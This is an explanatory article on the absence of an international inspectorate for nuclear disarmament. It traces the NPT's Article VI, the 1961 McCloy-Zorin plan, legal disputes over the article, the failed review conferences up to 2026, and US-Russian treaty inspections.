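# Why no international body verifies nuclear disarmament

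## Who inspects what in the nuclear treaties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main international agreement on nuclear weapons and covers nearly every state. Most of its parties have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they keep this promise. All parties, including five that have nuclear weapons, have also promised to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament, but no standing international body is responsible for checking that a state has given up its warheads.

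Because so much nuclear inspection takes place, it is easy to overlook that no international body verifies disarmament. The gap becomes clear when one looks at which treaty commitment each inspectorate exists to check.

### Two classes of state, three undertakings

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published on the website of the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

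Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but only five count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India held its first test in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cut-off for nuclear-weapon states, so it could join today only as a state without nuclear weapons.

At its core, the treaty bars more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. In Article II the non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and in Article I the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to hand any over or help others to make them. In partial return, Article IV affirms every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful use, and parties in a position to share equipment and know-how agree to do so. In Article VI all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.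 Karim Haggag, who directs the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), described this exchange in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) as a "grand bargain" in which other states forgo nuclear forces of their own if the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament. The parties hold a conference roughly every five years to review progress on the bargain. The 2026 conference closed on 22 May without an agreed final document, as had the previous two.

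Of these undertakings, only non-acquisition is subject to inspection. Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but the treaty has no similar provision for verifying the disarmament undertaking in Article VI. Adding one would be difficult because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

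### What safeguards check

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, are meant to catch diversion, the transfer of uranium or plutonium from a civilian programme to a bomb. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit to measure and sample the material and compare the results with the declaration. They leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move the material unnoticed between visits.

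John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, writes in *Verifying the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons and Providing Assurance against Breakout* (2018) that inspectors have to check a state's declaration for both correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if the declared items are there and are as described, and complete if the state has hidden nothing. Completeness is much harder to verify because no inspector can prove that something does not exist. Inspectors instead work out what traces a hidden plant or stock would leave, and look for those. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places for this purpose.

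According to the IAEA, its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, and 182 states had comprehensive agreements, the kind that Article III requires. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. It drew no conclusion for 15 states whose agreements still follow a 1974 template for countries with little or no nuclear material. Legal authority does not guarantee access. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had earlier declared at several of its facilities.

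This system does not cover warheads in nuclear-weapon states, because the duty to accept safeguards falls only on non-nuclear-weapon states and extends only to "peaceful nuclear activities". The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* compares the comprehensive agreement with two weaker types, which are the ones that countries with nuclear weapons have. The five nuclear-weapon states have made voluntary offers, under which the agency inspects selected facilities. They may withdraw material from inspection and still be in full compliance. India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, which cover only the plants and materials listed in them.

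*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the IAEA and its members deliberately designed safeguards for non-proliferation, "rather than for arms control or disarmament". Inspectors therefore spend their time on the smaller part of the world's fissile material (the highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium that a nuclear explosion requires). Using figures for 2014, Carlson put the world total at 1,873 tonnes, of which 83 per cent was in military programmes.

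### The weapons outside the system

The best public estimates of the nine arsenals come from a small group of researchers who publish through both SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives these figures for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, stored warheads are in reserve, and retired warheads have left military service but are still intact.

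| State | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

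*A dash means none, a negligible number or no available figure.*

These figures are estimates, and their quality varies a great deal. The American row rests partly on numbers that the US government has declassified, while Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The FAS version, *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), gives the same total, but the two versions share authors, so this is not independent confirmation. Governments are also releasing less of the data that such estimates rely on. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021, the United States and Russia stopped exchanging public data on their deployed forces in 2023, and France announced in early 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal.

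The world had about 70,300 nuclear weapons in 1986. The total has since fallen by some 58,000, mostly in the 1990s, but no international inspectorate has confirmed the dismantling of any of these weapons except South Africa's handful. Nobody seriously doubts that the reductions happened, but outsiders know about them from the governments concerned, intelligence agencies, and researchers using satellite images and budget documents.

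### Counting, dismantling and proving that nothing is left

Verifying disarmament involves at least three different tasks, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

Counting deployed weapons is the most familiar kind of inspection, because the United States and Russia did it for decades. New START, their last treaty, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026 (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2026). (The estimates above are higher because they include bombs and cruise missiles stored at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently.) Such a limit covers only weapons that are ready to launch. When a crew moves a warhead from a missile to a storage bunker, the deployed count drops by one, but the warhead still exists. The United States and Russia each have more warheads in storage than deployed.

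Confirming that a warhead has been dismantled requires tracking that specific warhead until it is destroyed. Carlson describes how this might work. The owner presents an item and declares it to be a warhead. Inspectors check that it has the properties a warhead should have, such as a plausible mass and radiation signature, without learning its exact shape, mass or composition, which are secret. The item then goes into monitored storage and later to a specially built facility, where inspectors check that the material coming out matches what went in. Technicians melt down or otherwise process the nuclear parts until nothing about them is secret, after which ordinary safeguards can apply. The hard part is keeping the chain of custody unbroken, because the item could be swapped for another during any gap.

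The United States and Russia now dismantle their retired warheads with no foreign inspectors present. The pace is slow. Kristensen and Korda report that the United States dismantled 184 warheads in 2020, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia dismantles between 50 and 200 a year. The closest thing to outside checking covered only uranium that had already been removed from warheads. Between 1993 and 2013 the United States bought 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russia's weapons programme, diluted for use in American power stations, and each country inspected the other's part of the work. Dismantling warheads also does not dispose of the material in them. Nearly 20,000 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, are stored at the Pantex plant in Texas.

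To confirm that a whole programme is gone, inspectors must again check that a country's declaration is complete, this time in a country that has had every opportunity to hide things. By Carlson's figures, warheads in service or retired contain only about 22 per cent of the world's fissile material. Naval fuel accounts for another 16 per cent, more than all the active warheads, and other government stocks for 37 per cent. Even if every declared warhead and the material in it were removed, most of the military material would remain. The standard of proof also rises as arsenals shrink. Ten hidden warheads make little difference between countries that have 5,000 each, but they would give their owner a monopoly if no other country had any. Caughley similarly argues in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a survey for the UN's disarmament research institute, that the stakes in preventing "breakout",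 a sudden return to nuclear arms, would be considerable when the last weapons are eliminated.

### Duties and their inspectors

Set side by side, the main duties and the bodies that check them look like this:

| Duty | Inspector | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not diverting nuclear material to weapons | IAEA | Working, with gaps |
| Not testing nuclear weapons | Test-ban organisation (CTBTO) | Monitoring runs; treaty not in force |
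| Destroying chemical weapons | OPCW | All declared stockpiles verified as destroyed, 2023 |
| Keeping to US-Russian limits on deployed weapons | The two parties | Treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Nuclear disarmament | Nobody | No standing body |

The last row looks strange beside the chemical one. States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, must declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection by a dedicated body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The OPCW (2023) confirmed on 7 July 2023 that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed, after workers at a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition. The United States had taken more than 30 years to eliminate its stockpile. According to an editorial from VOA, the US government broadcaster, this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an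 entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction. Verifying that declared weapons were destroyed does not establish that states declared everything they had. Even so, great powers with large arsenals let international inspectors watch them destroy a whole class of weapon, which has no nuclear equivalent.

### A mandate, as distinct from an ability

The last row lacks a standing body with a mandate, meaning the legal authority and duty to check that nuclear-armed states are disarming. Caughley divides verification into monitoring what states do, analysing any evidence of a breach, and determining whether a breach has occurred. Trained people with good instruments can do the monitoring and much of the analysis. But a finding that a state has committed a breach carries legal weight only if states have agreed beforehand who may make it.

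The test-ban organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect a nuclear explosion, but it cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test until the treaty enters into force.

Lack of expertise is less of an obstacle to verifying nuclear disarmament than one might expect. Carlson argues that "we are not starting with a blank sheet", and points to safeguards, US-Russian inspections and joint projects that have tested methods for checking warheads. This is fair, but much of the work on warheads consists of demonstrations, and no inspectorate has ever tried to confirm that a country with a large arsenal has declared everything. As a precedent, the IAEA verified the end of South Africa's weapons programme in the 1990s, although South Africa had already dismantled its bombs.

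Two treaties also contain limited mandates for verifying disarmament. The IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) notes that the Pelindaba Treaty, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, provides for the agency to have a role in verifying the dismantling and destruction of nuclear devices. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons provides for an authority to verify disarmament, but its parties have not yet designated one. Neither provision applies to any of the 12,187 warheads in the table, since no African state has nuclear weapons today and no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban. Caughley points out that nobody can take these weapons from their owners by force, so the owners will have to consent to whatever mechanism verifies their elimination.

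## The inspectorate planned in 1961 and the treaty article without one

The United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest owners of nuclear weapons, once agreed on paper that an international body should inspect their disarmament. In the summer of 1961 John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin held three months of talks in Washington, Moscow and New York. They agreed on eight principles for future negotiations, usually known as the McCloy-Zorin principles. The sixth called for an International Disarmament Organization.

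### The International Disarmament Organization

On 20 September 1961, the Soviet and American ambassadors, Zorin and Stevenson, sent the UN General Assembly their *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*. Its goal was "general and complete disarmament". Every state would disband its armed forces, keep only the non-nuclear arms it needed for internal order, and supply troops for a UN peace force. States would give up nuclear weapons along with tanks, warships and military academies. They would disarm in stages, and no new stage could begin until the parties had decided that the last one was complete and verified, and that any extra inspection arrangements for the next were ready.

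Every party would belong to the International Disarmament Organization, which would work within the United Nations framework. Its inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto" to all the places they needed to see. The veto was contentious because a 1946 US plan to put atomic energy under UN control had failed partly over whether the Soviet Union could use its Security Council veto to shield violators from punishment.

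It is doubtful that either side expected much to come of this. On 2 September the U.S. Department of State sent its delegation in New York an American draft that already included the Organization, along with *Telegram 428 to USUN*. In the telegram, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the delegation to make no unnecessary concessions. The Berlin Wall had just gone up and the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear tests, and Rusk thought an agreement on principles at such a moment would be "a sham rather than reality".

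Two weeks later the negotiators wanted to accept the text. McCloy and Dean, in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, argued that a refusal would look like a pretext, and that agreement would break the Soviet "monopoly on general and complete disarmament" as a cause. They also advised briefing the press so that nobody would think disarmament was imminent. Rusk told the White House by telephone that he could live with the text, since it was "not a disarmament agreement or plan". The American promise of an inspectorate was therefore at least partly diplomatic positioning, and Zorin soon accused the West of such positioning.

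### Weapons destroyed and weapons kept

The two governments could agree on the principles only by leaving out a sentence the Americans wanted. It said that inspectors would check the agreed reductions and also confirm that the forces a state kept did not exceed the agreed levels. The Soviet side accepted everything in the draft except that sentence. McCloy and Dean recommended dropping it and restating the American position in a letter to Zorin, in the US disarmament plan and in public speeches. The final text therefore promised inspectors access to all necessary places without settling whether these included bases where a state kept its remaining missiles.

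The argument resumed before a General Assembly committee on 15 November, and the United Nations minutes, *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961), record both cases at length. Stevenson argued that watching a state destroy one weapon was pointless without a guarantee that it was not building two more. He warned that inspectors might see only the scrapping of obsolete equipment, while states would "disarm in public" and rearm in private. The danger, he said, would lie in the remaining weapons, however many the parties destroyed.

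Zorin, who had opened the meeting, said that the Soviet Union wanted strict control over disarmament from the very beginning, without any veto. But he said that inspecting the weapons states kept would be "a legalized espionage system" and would give an advantage to any state planning to attack. According to him, the only practical disarmament in the first stage of the American programme was a cut in each side's forces to 2.1 million, while inspectors would inspect all remaining forces, the atomic industry and the means of delivering nuclear weapons.

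Both arguments are sound but incomplete. Suppose a state declares 100 missiles and destroys 30 in front of inspectors. The inspectors know that 30 are gone, but not whether 70 remain or 170. Safeguards inspectors face the same problem of completeness, and Stevenson was right that watching destruction does not solve it. But a list of the 70 remaining missiles and their locations would also give the other side a list of targets, and in the early stages that side would still have most of its own missiles to aim at them. The Soviet Union had more to lose from disclosure because secrecy was hiding its weakness. Zorin told the committee that everyone knew the Soviet Union was ahead in the means of delivering nuclear weapons, but American intelligence had concluded that September that the Soviets had at most a few dozen intercontinental missiles.

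The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered to accept whatever control the West proposed if the West accepted the Soviet programme for total disarmament. The offer did little to help, because the Americans would not commit themselves to disarm without knowing what the Soviets had kept, and the Soviets would not reveal this until the Americans were committed.

### Two draft treaties and a compromise on inspection

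In March 1962 the Soviet Union presented a full draft treaty based on the principles, and on 18 April the United States presented an outline of its own. The Organization had much the same structure in both, with a conference of all the parties and a smaller Control Council, where the great powers had permanent seats, to direct the inspections. The Soviet text left all enforcement to the Security Council, where the veto still applied. It also called for a preparatory commission to start building the Organization as soon as states had signed.

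The drafts differed on what inspectors could see and when. Under the Soviet draft, inspectors would attend the destruction of weapons and the disbanding of troops, and financial inspectors would examine the records of military budgets. Inspectors would gain the right to go anywhere at any time only after disarmament was complete, to make sure nobody rearmed.

The American answer to the espionage objection was inspection by zones, which the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) offers as one possible arrangement. It would have worked like this:

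1. Each state divides its territory into zones and declares the total arms and forces in each, without giving their exact locations.
2. Other parties choose a zone for inspection, on an agreed timetable. The state under inspection and its associates have no say in the choice.
3. The state then declares exactly where everything in that zone is, and inspectors check by air and on the ground while making sure that nothing moves in or out undeclared.
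4. The zone stays open to inspection afterwards. More zones follow, until the inspectors have covered the whole country by the end of the last stage.

A state would therefore reveal its forces roughly as fast as the others gave up theirs. The scheme also deters cheating before the inspectors have seen much. If a country had ten zones and inspectors opened three in the first stage, hiding illegal missiles in one zone would carry a 30 per cent risk of exposure in that stage, assuming inspectors find whatever is in an open zone. The risk would reach 100 per cent by the end. The scheme is weakest in the early stages, when cheating is most likely to go undetected.

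The American outline had a fairly straightforward way to check ordinary weapons. A state would move the arms due for elimination into depots under the Organization's supervision and destroy or convert them there. The outline was much vaguer about nuclear warheads. States would stop making fissile material for weapons, declare every plant capable of producing it, and place agreed quantities of existing material under inspection. In the second stage they would begin to destroy the non-nuclear parts of weapons, and at the end of that stage they would register their remaining warheads. The parties would agree in the first stage to examine the "remaining unresolved questions" about how to reduce and eliminate the stockpiles. The Soviet draft assigned inspectors to control the elimination of nuclear weapons but did not explain how they would recognise one.

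### How the plan lapsed

The Organization was never voted down. The drafts went to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, with eight non-aligned members. The committee reported to the United Nations that it had discussed the preamble, the opening part and the first two stages, and that the co-chairmen had produced a working draft of the preamble.

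Both sides kept revising their texts, but the changes did not settle the dispute over retained arms. In September 1962 the Soviet Union lengthened its timetable and agreed that the two powers could keep some missiles beyond the first stage. The United States' *Outline of basic provisions of a treaty on general and complete disarmament* (1965) lists no amendments after 14 August 1963, while Soviet diplomats were still submitting changes in April 1965.

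Meanwhile the superpowers were able to agree on smaller measures. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each superpower could monitor the other's compliance from outside its territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors and avoided the dispute over inspection. Research on an inspectorate continued after the negotiations ended. In June 1968 the Washington Center of Foreign Policy Research (1968) completed a study, under the auspices of the US disarmament agency, that included designs for an "international arms control organization". The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature the following month.

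### The negotiation of Article VI

The Geneva committee had turned to non-proliferation in 1965, and the main argument there was about what the states with nuclear weapons would give in return. Christopher Ford, a lawyer who was then the US special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, recounts in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) that India, Sweden and others wanted to link the treaty to disarmament measures. The American and Soviet delegations refused, arguing that a formal link would endanger both aims.

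The non-aligned states were divided over how hard to push. India and the United Arab Republic (as Egypt then called itself) wanted the treaty tightly linked to disarmament measures, including cuts in existing stocks, but the other non-aligned members of the committee did not support them. In September 1965 all eight agreed to ask, in a memorandum, that the treaty be "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and reduce stocks. The words "or followed by" were a considerable concession because they allowed the steps to come later and outside the treaty. The United States instead proposed that the parties meet after some years to review the treaty, when they could raise any widespread concern about the lack of progress on disarmament. The review conferences originated in this proposal.

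The two superpowers' joint draft of 1967 had no disarmament article. At Canada's suggestion, the superpowers instead put a declaration of intent in the preamble, which sets out a treaty's purposes but does not by itself impose duties. Most of the committee's non-nuclear members wanted more. Mexico proposed an article under which parties would "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards a list of specific goals, including a complete test ban and the elimination of stockpiles. The superpowers kept the commitment to pursue negotiations but dropped the list. They included Article VI in their revised draft of January 1968, and its wording was final on 11 March after a slight change.

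In *"Disarmament" Under the NPT* (2012), a study of the article, the American lawyer Kiernan likewise credits Mexico and other non-nuclear states with getting a disarmament provision into a treaty that had none. The provision created a duty to negotiate, but it named no measures, set no deadline and gave no one the job of checking compliance.

### Where the word "control" went

Article VI commits every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on three subjects: measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", measures relating to nuclear disarmament, and "a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control". In diplomatic usage at the time, "control" meant inspection and verification. The phrase "strict and effective international control" also appears in the sixth McCloy-Zorin principle, which requires enough control to assure everyone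 that all parties are keeping their word, and provides for the International Disarmament Organization. Article VI repeats the phrase but does not provide for a body to carry out inspection and verification.

In Article VI, the phrase "under strict and effective international control" grammatically applies to the treaty on general and complete disarmament, not to nuclear disarmament. Read literally, the article does not mention verification in connection with nuclear disarmament.

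The omission was probably less of an oversight than it now appears. In the preamble, the parties look forward to eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Nuclear disarmament would not need its own inspectors if that larger treaty provided them. But by 1968 efforts to conclude the larger treaty were making no progress, and the drafters had no other inspectorate in view. Article III, by contrast, sets a timetable for states to conclude their safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

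### A duty to pursue or a duty to conclude

Lawyers have disagreed ever since about how much Article VI requires. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave its view in a July 1996 advisory opinion, after the General Assembly had asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The judges added unanimously that there is an obligation to pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to complete nuclear disarmament. They described this as a duty "to achieve a precise result".

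Ford rejects the Court's reading for several reasons. Advisory opinions do not bind states. Nobody had asked the Court about Article VI, so its remarks were an aside, as one of its judges, Stephen Schwebel, observed, and may have exceeded its powers. The article mentions only pursuing negotiations, and Articles I to III show that the drafters could write a firm obligation when they wanted one. A party can pursue negotiations honestly and fail because others will not cooperate, so it makes little sense to hold each party responsible for the outcome. Ford also draws on the negotiating history, quoting the American negotiator Gerard Smith, who said the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement". Kiernan cites a White House memorandum of January 1969 that went further, calling the article "an essentially hortatory statement".

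Ford's case is strong against the view that Article VI already obliges the nuclear-weapon states to dismantle a certain number of warheads by a certain date, because the negotiators considered specific steps and left them out. It is weaker against the Court's ruling that a promise to negotiate in good faith has to aim at agreement, since the Court did not read specific steps into the text. The Court had some basis for this ruling in its 1969 North Sea continental shelf case, where it ruled that parties under a duty to negotiate must make the negotiations meaningful and cannot just insist on their own position. Ford was also defending the United States, and his article ends by commending its record under Article VI as excellent.

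Ford has the stronger argument on usefulness. A duty on some 190 states to conclude an agreement that any of the important ones can block is very hard to apply to any single state. But a duty only to pursue negotiations is not much easier to apply, because a government can satisfy it with a few speeches a year. Ford allows that the treaty article might be better understood as an aspiration than as a rule anyone expected states to follow strictly.

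The preamble refers to easing international tension and strengthening trust "in order to facilitate" disarmament. Ford infers that relations must improve before disarmament, and that every state shares the burden of improving them. Critics can answer that Article VI contains no such condition, and that waiting for trust would let any nuclear-weapon state postpone negotiations by behaving badly.

Kiernan takes an intermediate position. "Nuclear disarmament" can mean either a world without nuclear weapons or the individual steps towards it, and Article VI calls for negotiations on "effective measures relating to" it. On this reading, negotiated partial cuts count as such measures and satisfy the article, so full compliance does not require reaching zero. Kiernan recommends this interpretation largely because it would help the United States answer complaints about its record. States that regard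 reaching zero as the whole purpose of the bargain have less reason to accept it.

The Court has not returned to the question. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. Of the nine, only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In October 2016 the judges dismissed those three cases because they found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

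### What an inspector could check

Suppose that the parties agreed tomorrow to appoint an inspectorate for Article VI. What would it inspect?

On Ford's reading, a state could meet its obligation in full while its arsenal grew, so the article leaves very little for an inspector to verify. The evidence of compliance would be whether a government turned up to negotiations, made proposals and responded to those of others. Historians and foreign ministries can judge that as well as anyone, and no instrument can measure good faith.

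The Court's reading at least includes a physical result, since inspectors could in principle check whether a state still has warheads. The judges also moved the phrase "strict and effective international control" so that it applies to nuclear disarmament itself, which makes verification part of what the parties must negotiate. Even so, inspectors would have nothing to do until the negotiations succeeded, because Article VI requires no declaration of stocks to check an arsenal against, sets no schedule of reductions and grants no right of access. A future treaty would have to supply all three, and presumably name the inspectors.

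On Kiernan's reading, inspectors would have more to check, and sooner, because each partial agreement could come with its own inspections. Washington and Moscow did something close to this. This approach produces inspectors for particular treaties, and their work ends when those treaties do, as New START did in February 2026.

There is no inspectorate partly because of how states wrote the obligation. An agency needs something definite to verify. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its inspectors declared stocks and deadlines for destroying them, but Article VI provides neither on any reading. Creating an agency would therefore achieve little without a more specific disarmament agreement. This does not explain why states wrote the article so loosely.

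### Promises at the review conferences

For a time, the treaty's review conferences made the obligation more specific. In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen "practical steps" for carrying out Article VI, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. Three of the steps concern verification. The parties called for completing the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA were working out how to inspect material from dismantled weapons. They also wanted the nuclear-weapon states to place fissile material no longer needed by their militaries under IAEA or other international verification, and they promised to further develop the "verification capabilities" that a world without nuclear weapons would need.

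That last promise commits the parties to work on verification methods, but does not specify who would use them or on whose warheads. The steps also have less legal weight than the treaty. Ford accepts that a review conference could have adopted an agreed interpretation of Article VI, but argues that the 2000 conference did not do so and created no new legal duties. The United States under President George W. Bush soon stopped supporting some of the steps, and the 2005 conference ended without agreement on anything substantial.

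The 2010 conference went better and produced an action plan with 64 points. All parties committed to apply the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency when carrying out their treaty obligations. The plan encourages the nuclear-weapon states to declare their surplus fissile material to the IAEA, and all states to support legally binding arrangements, within the context of the IAEA, to verify that this material never returns to weapons. The parties also agreed that it was important to cooperate in developing "efficient verification capabilities" for nuclear disarmament.

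This came closer than the 2000 steps to naming an inspector, since it links a specific agency to a specific task. But the task covers only material that a state has itself declared surplus, so a state that declares none has nothing to submit. And because the text only "encourages" submission, states don't have to submit even their surplus.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries, has asked for a standing committee to monitor the disarmament steps of the nuclear-weapon states. The treaty's parties now meet for about four weeks every five years, with shorter preparatory sessions in between, and the committee would have given the treaty a body that worked on disarmament continuously. Its diplomats would have had no right to enter weapons plants and could have worked only from what governments chose to report. But the committee might have pressed governments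 to report in more detail, and inspectors would first need a detailed baseline. No review conference has set up the committee. The conferences decide by consensus, so any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can block it.

### The failure of 2026

The conferences decide by consensus, and the last three have failed to reach it. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. On 22 May 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus on an eight-page draft.

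The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the breakdown largely to paragraph 15 of the final draft, which stated that Iran can never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told its reporters that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. Viet never put the draft up for a decision, so no state formally blocked it.

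Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that this was the third deadlock over a single regional issue, and that future conferences should not focus on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them. The argument has some merit, since none of the three conferences collapsed over verification, or even over disarmament in general. But the parties might still have failed to agree if Iran had stayed off the agenda. Viet called the paragraph "a very important reason" for the impasse and added that more than one section of the text had run into difficulties.

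A final document could have renewed the promises of 2000 and 2010 or made them more precise, but only a treaty could have given anyone the right to inspect a warhead. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) still found the parties at odds over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, an analysis for the UN's disarmament research institute. The 2010 action plan remains the last text on verifying disarmament that a review conference has adopted.

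## Inspections between the United States and Russia

While the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty were negotiating promises about verification, the two largest nuclear powers were already inspecting each other's weapons. For most of the years between 1988 and 2020, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, sent teams to each other's missile bases under treaties between the two countries. No international body took part.

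### From satellites to inspectors

The first US-Soviet limits on nuclear arms, agreed in 1972, relied on "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a country's own satellites and other intelligence instruments. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. The negotiators therefore limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos and submarine launch tubes. Satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, and they had trouble tracking missiles on trucks.

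Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev went further in December 1987, when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, many of them carried on trucks. According to Mayhew and colleagues, inspectors could visit the missile bases and support sites listed in a memorandum to the treaty, and every site where crews destroyed missiles. For thirteen years they also monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country. A total ban is easier to check than a limit, because any missile of the banned type is a violation. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

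The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 covered long-range weapons, many of which the two sides intended to keep. In 1961 Zorin had called inspecting retained weapons legalised espionage, but thirty years later Soviet negotiators accepted it. By then the United States probably had less to learn from it. American satellites had long since mapped the Soviet silos, so a list of their locations revealed little, and a submarine at sea has no fixed location to declare.

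| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–2019 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
| Limits on each side | No ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 deployed warheads; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not |
| How warheads counted | Not at all | A fixed number for each type of missile | The actual number on each missile |
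| Factory monitoring | Yes, until 2001 | Yes | No |
| Warheads taken off missiles | Owner kept them | Owner kept them | Owner kept them |

The fixed warhead numbers in START I could be far from the actual numbers. In July 2009 the United States declared more than 5,900 deployed warheads under the treaty's counting rules, while the Pentagon put the actual number below 2,200. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, counted the warheads actually on the missiles. That made the figures more accurate, but it also meant that inspectors had to check the missiles in person.

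### Following a missile

Under New START, Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before a new missile left the Votkinsk plant in the Urals, so that American satellites could watch for it. Each missile kept the same unique identifier for life, and Russia sent further notifications when the missile reached a base, went into a silo or came out for maintenance. Every six months, each country sent the other a full update on the numbers, types and locations of its weapons.

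An inspector who later found the missile could compare its code with the records. A missile with an unlisted code, or one found away from its recorded location, would be evidence of cheating. To hide a missile, Russia would have had to keep it out of the records from the factory onwards, keep it out of sight of satellites, and make sure no inspector ever came across it.

Most of the information still came from satellites and other intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, inspections served mainly to confirm the data the two sides had exchanged. The treaty repeated the rule against hiding weapons from satellites, with exceptions for normal cover at missile bases. Either side could raise doubts in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where diplomats and officers from both countries met in private at least twice a year.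 The commission had no chairman from a third country and no power to rule on a dispute.

Critics thought that New START had given up too much. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *New START* compared the treaty with START I and found that only two of START I's main verification provisions had survived relatively intact. START I had allowed 28 inspections a year, and New START allowed 18. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty, replied that each of the ten visits to bases with deployed weapons accomplished what had taken two inspections under START I. Counted that way, those ten visits and the eight to other sites equaled 28 inspections under the old rules. New START also covered only 35 sites, all in Russia, while START I had covered 70 in four former Soviet republics.

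The reply works for inspections of bases but not for the loss of permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the George W. Bush administration had agreed to end the monitoring and that Russia refused to bring it back. Advance notice and satellites were a weaker check on how many missiles Russia was building.

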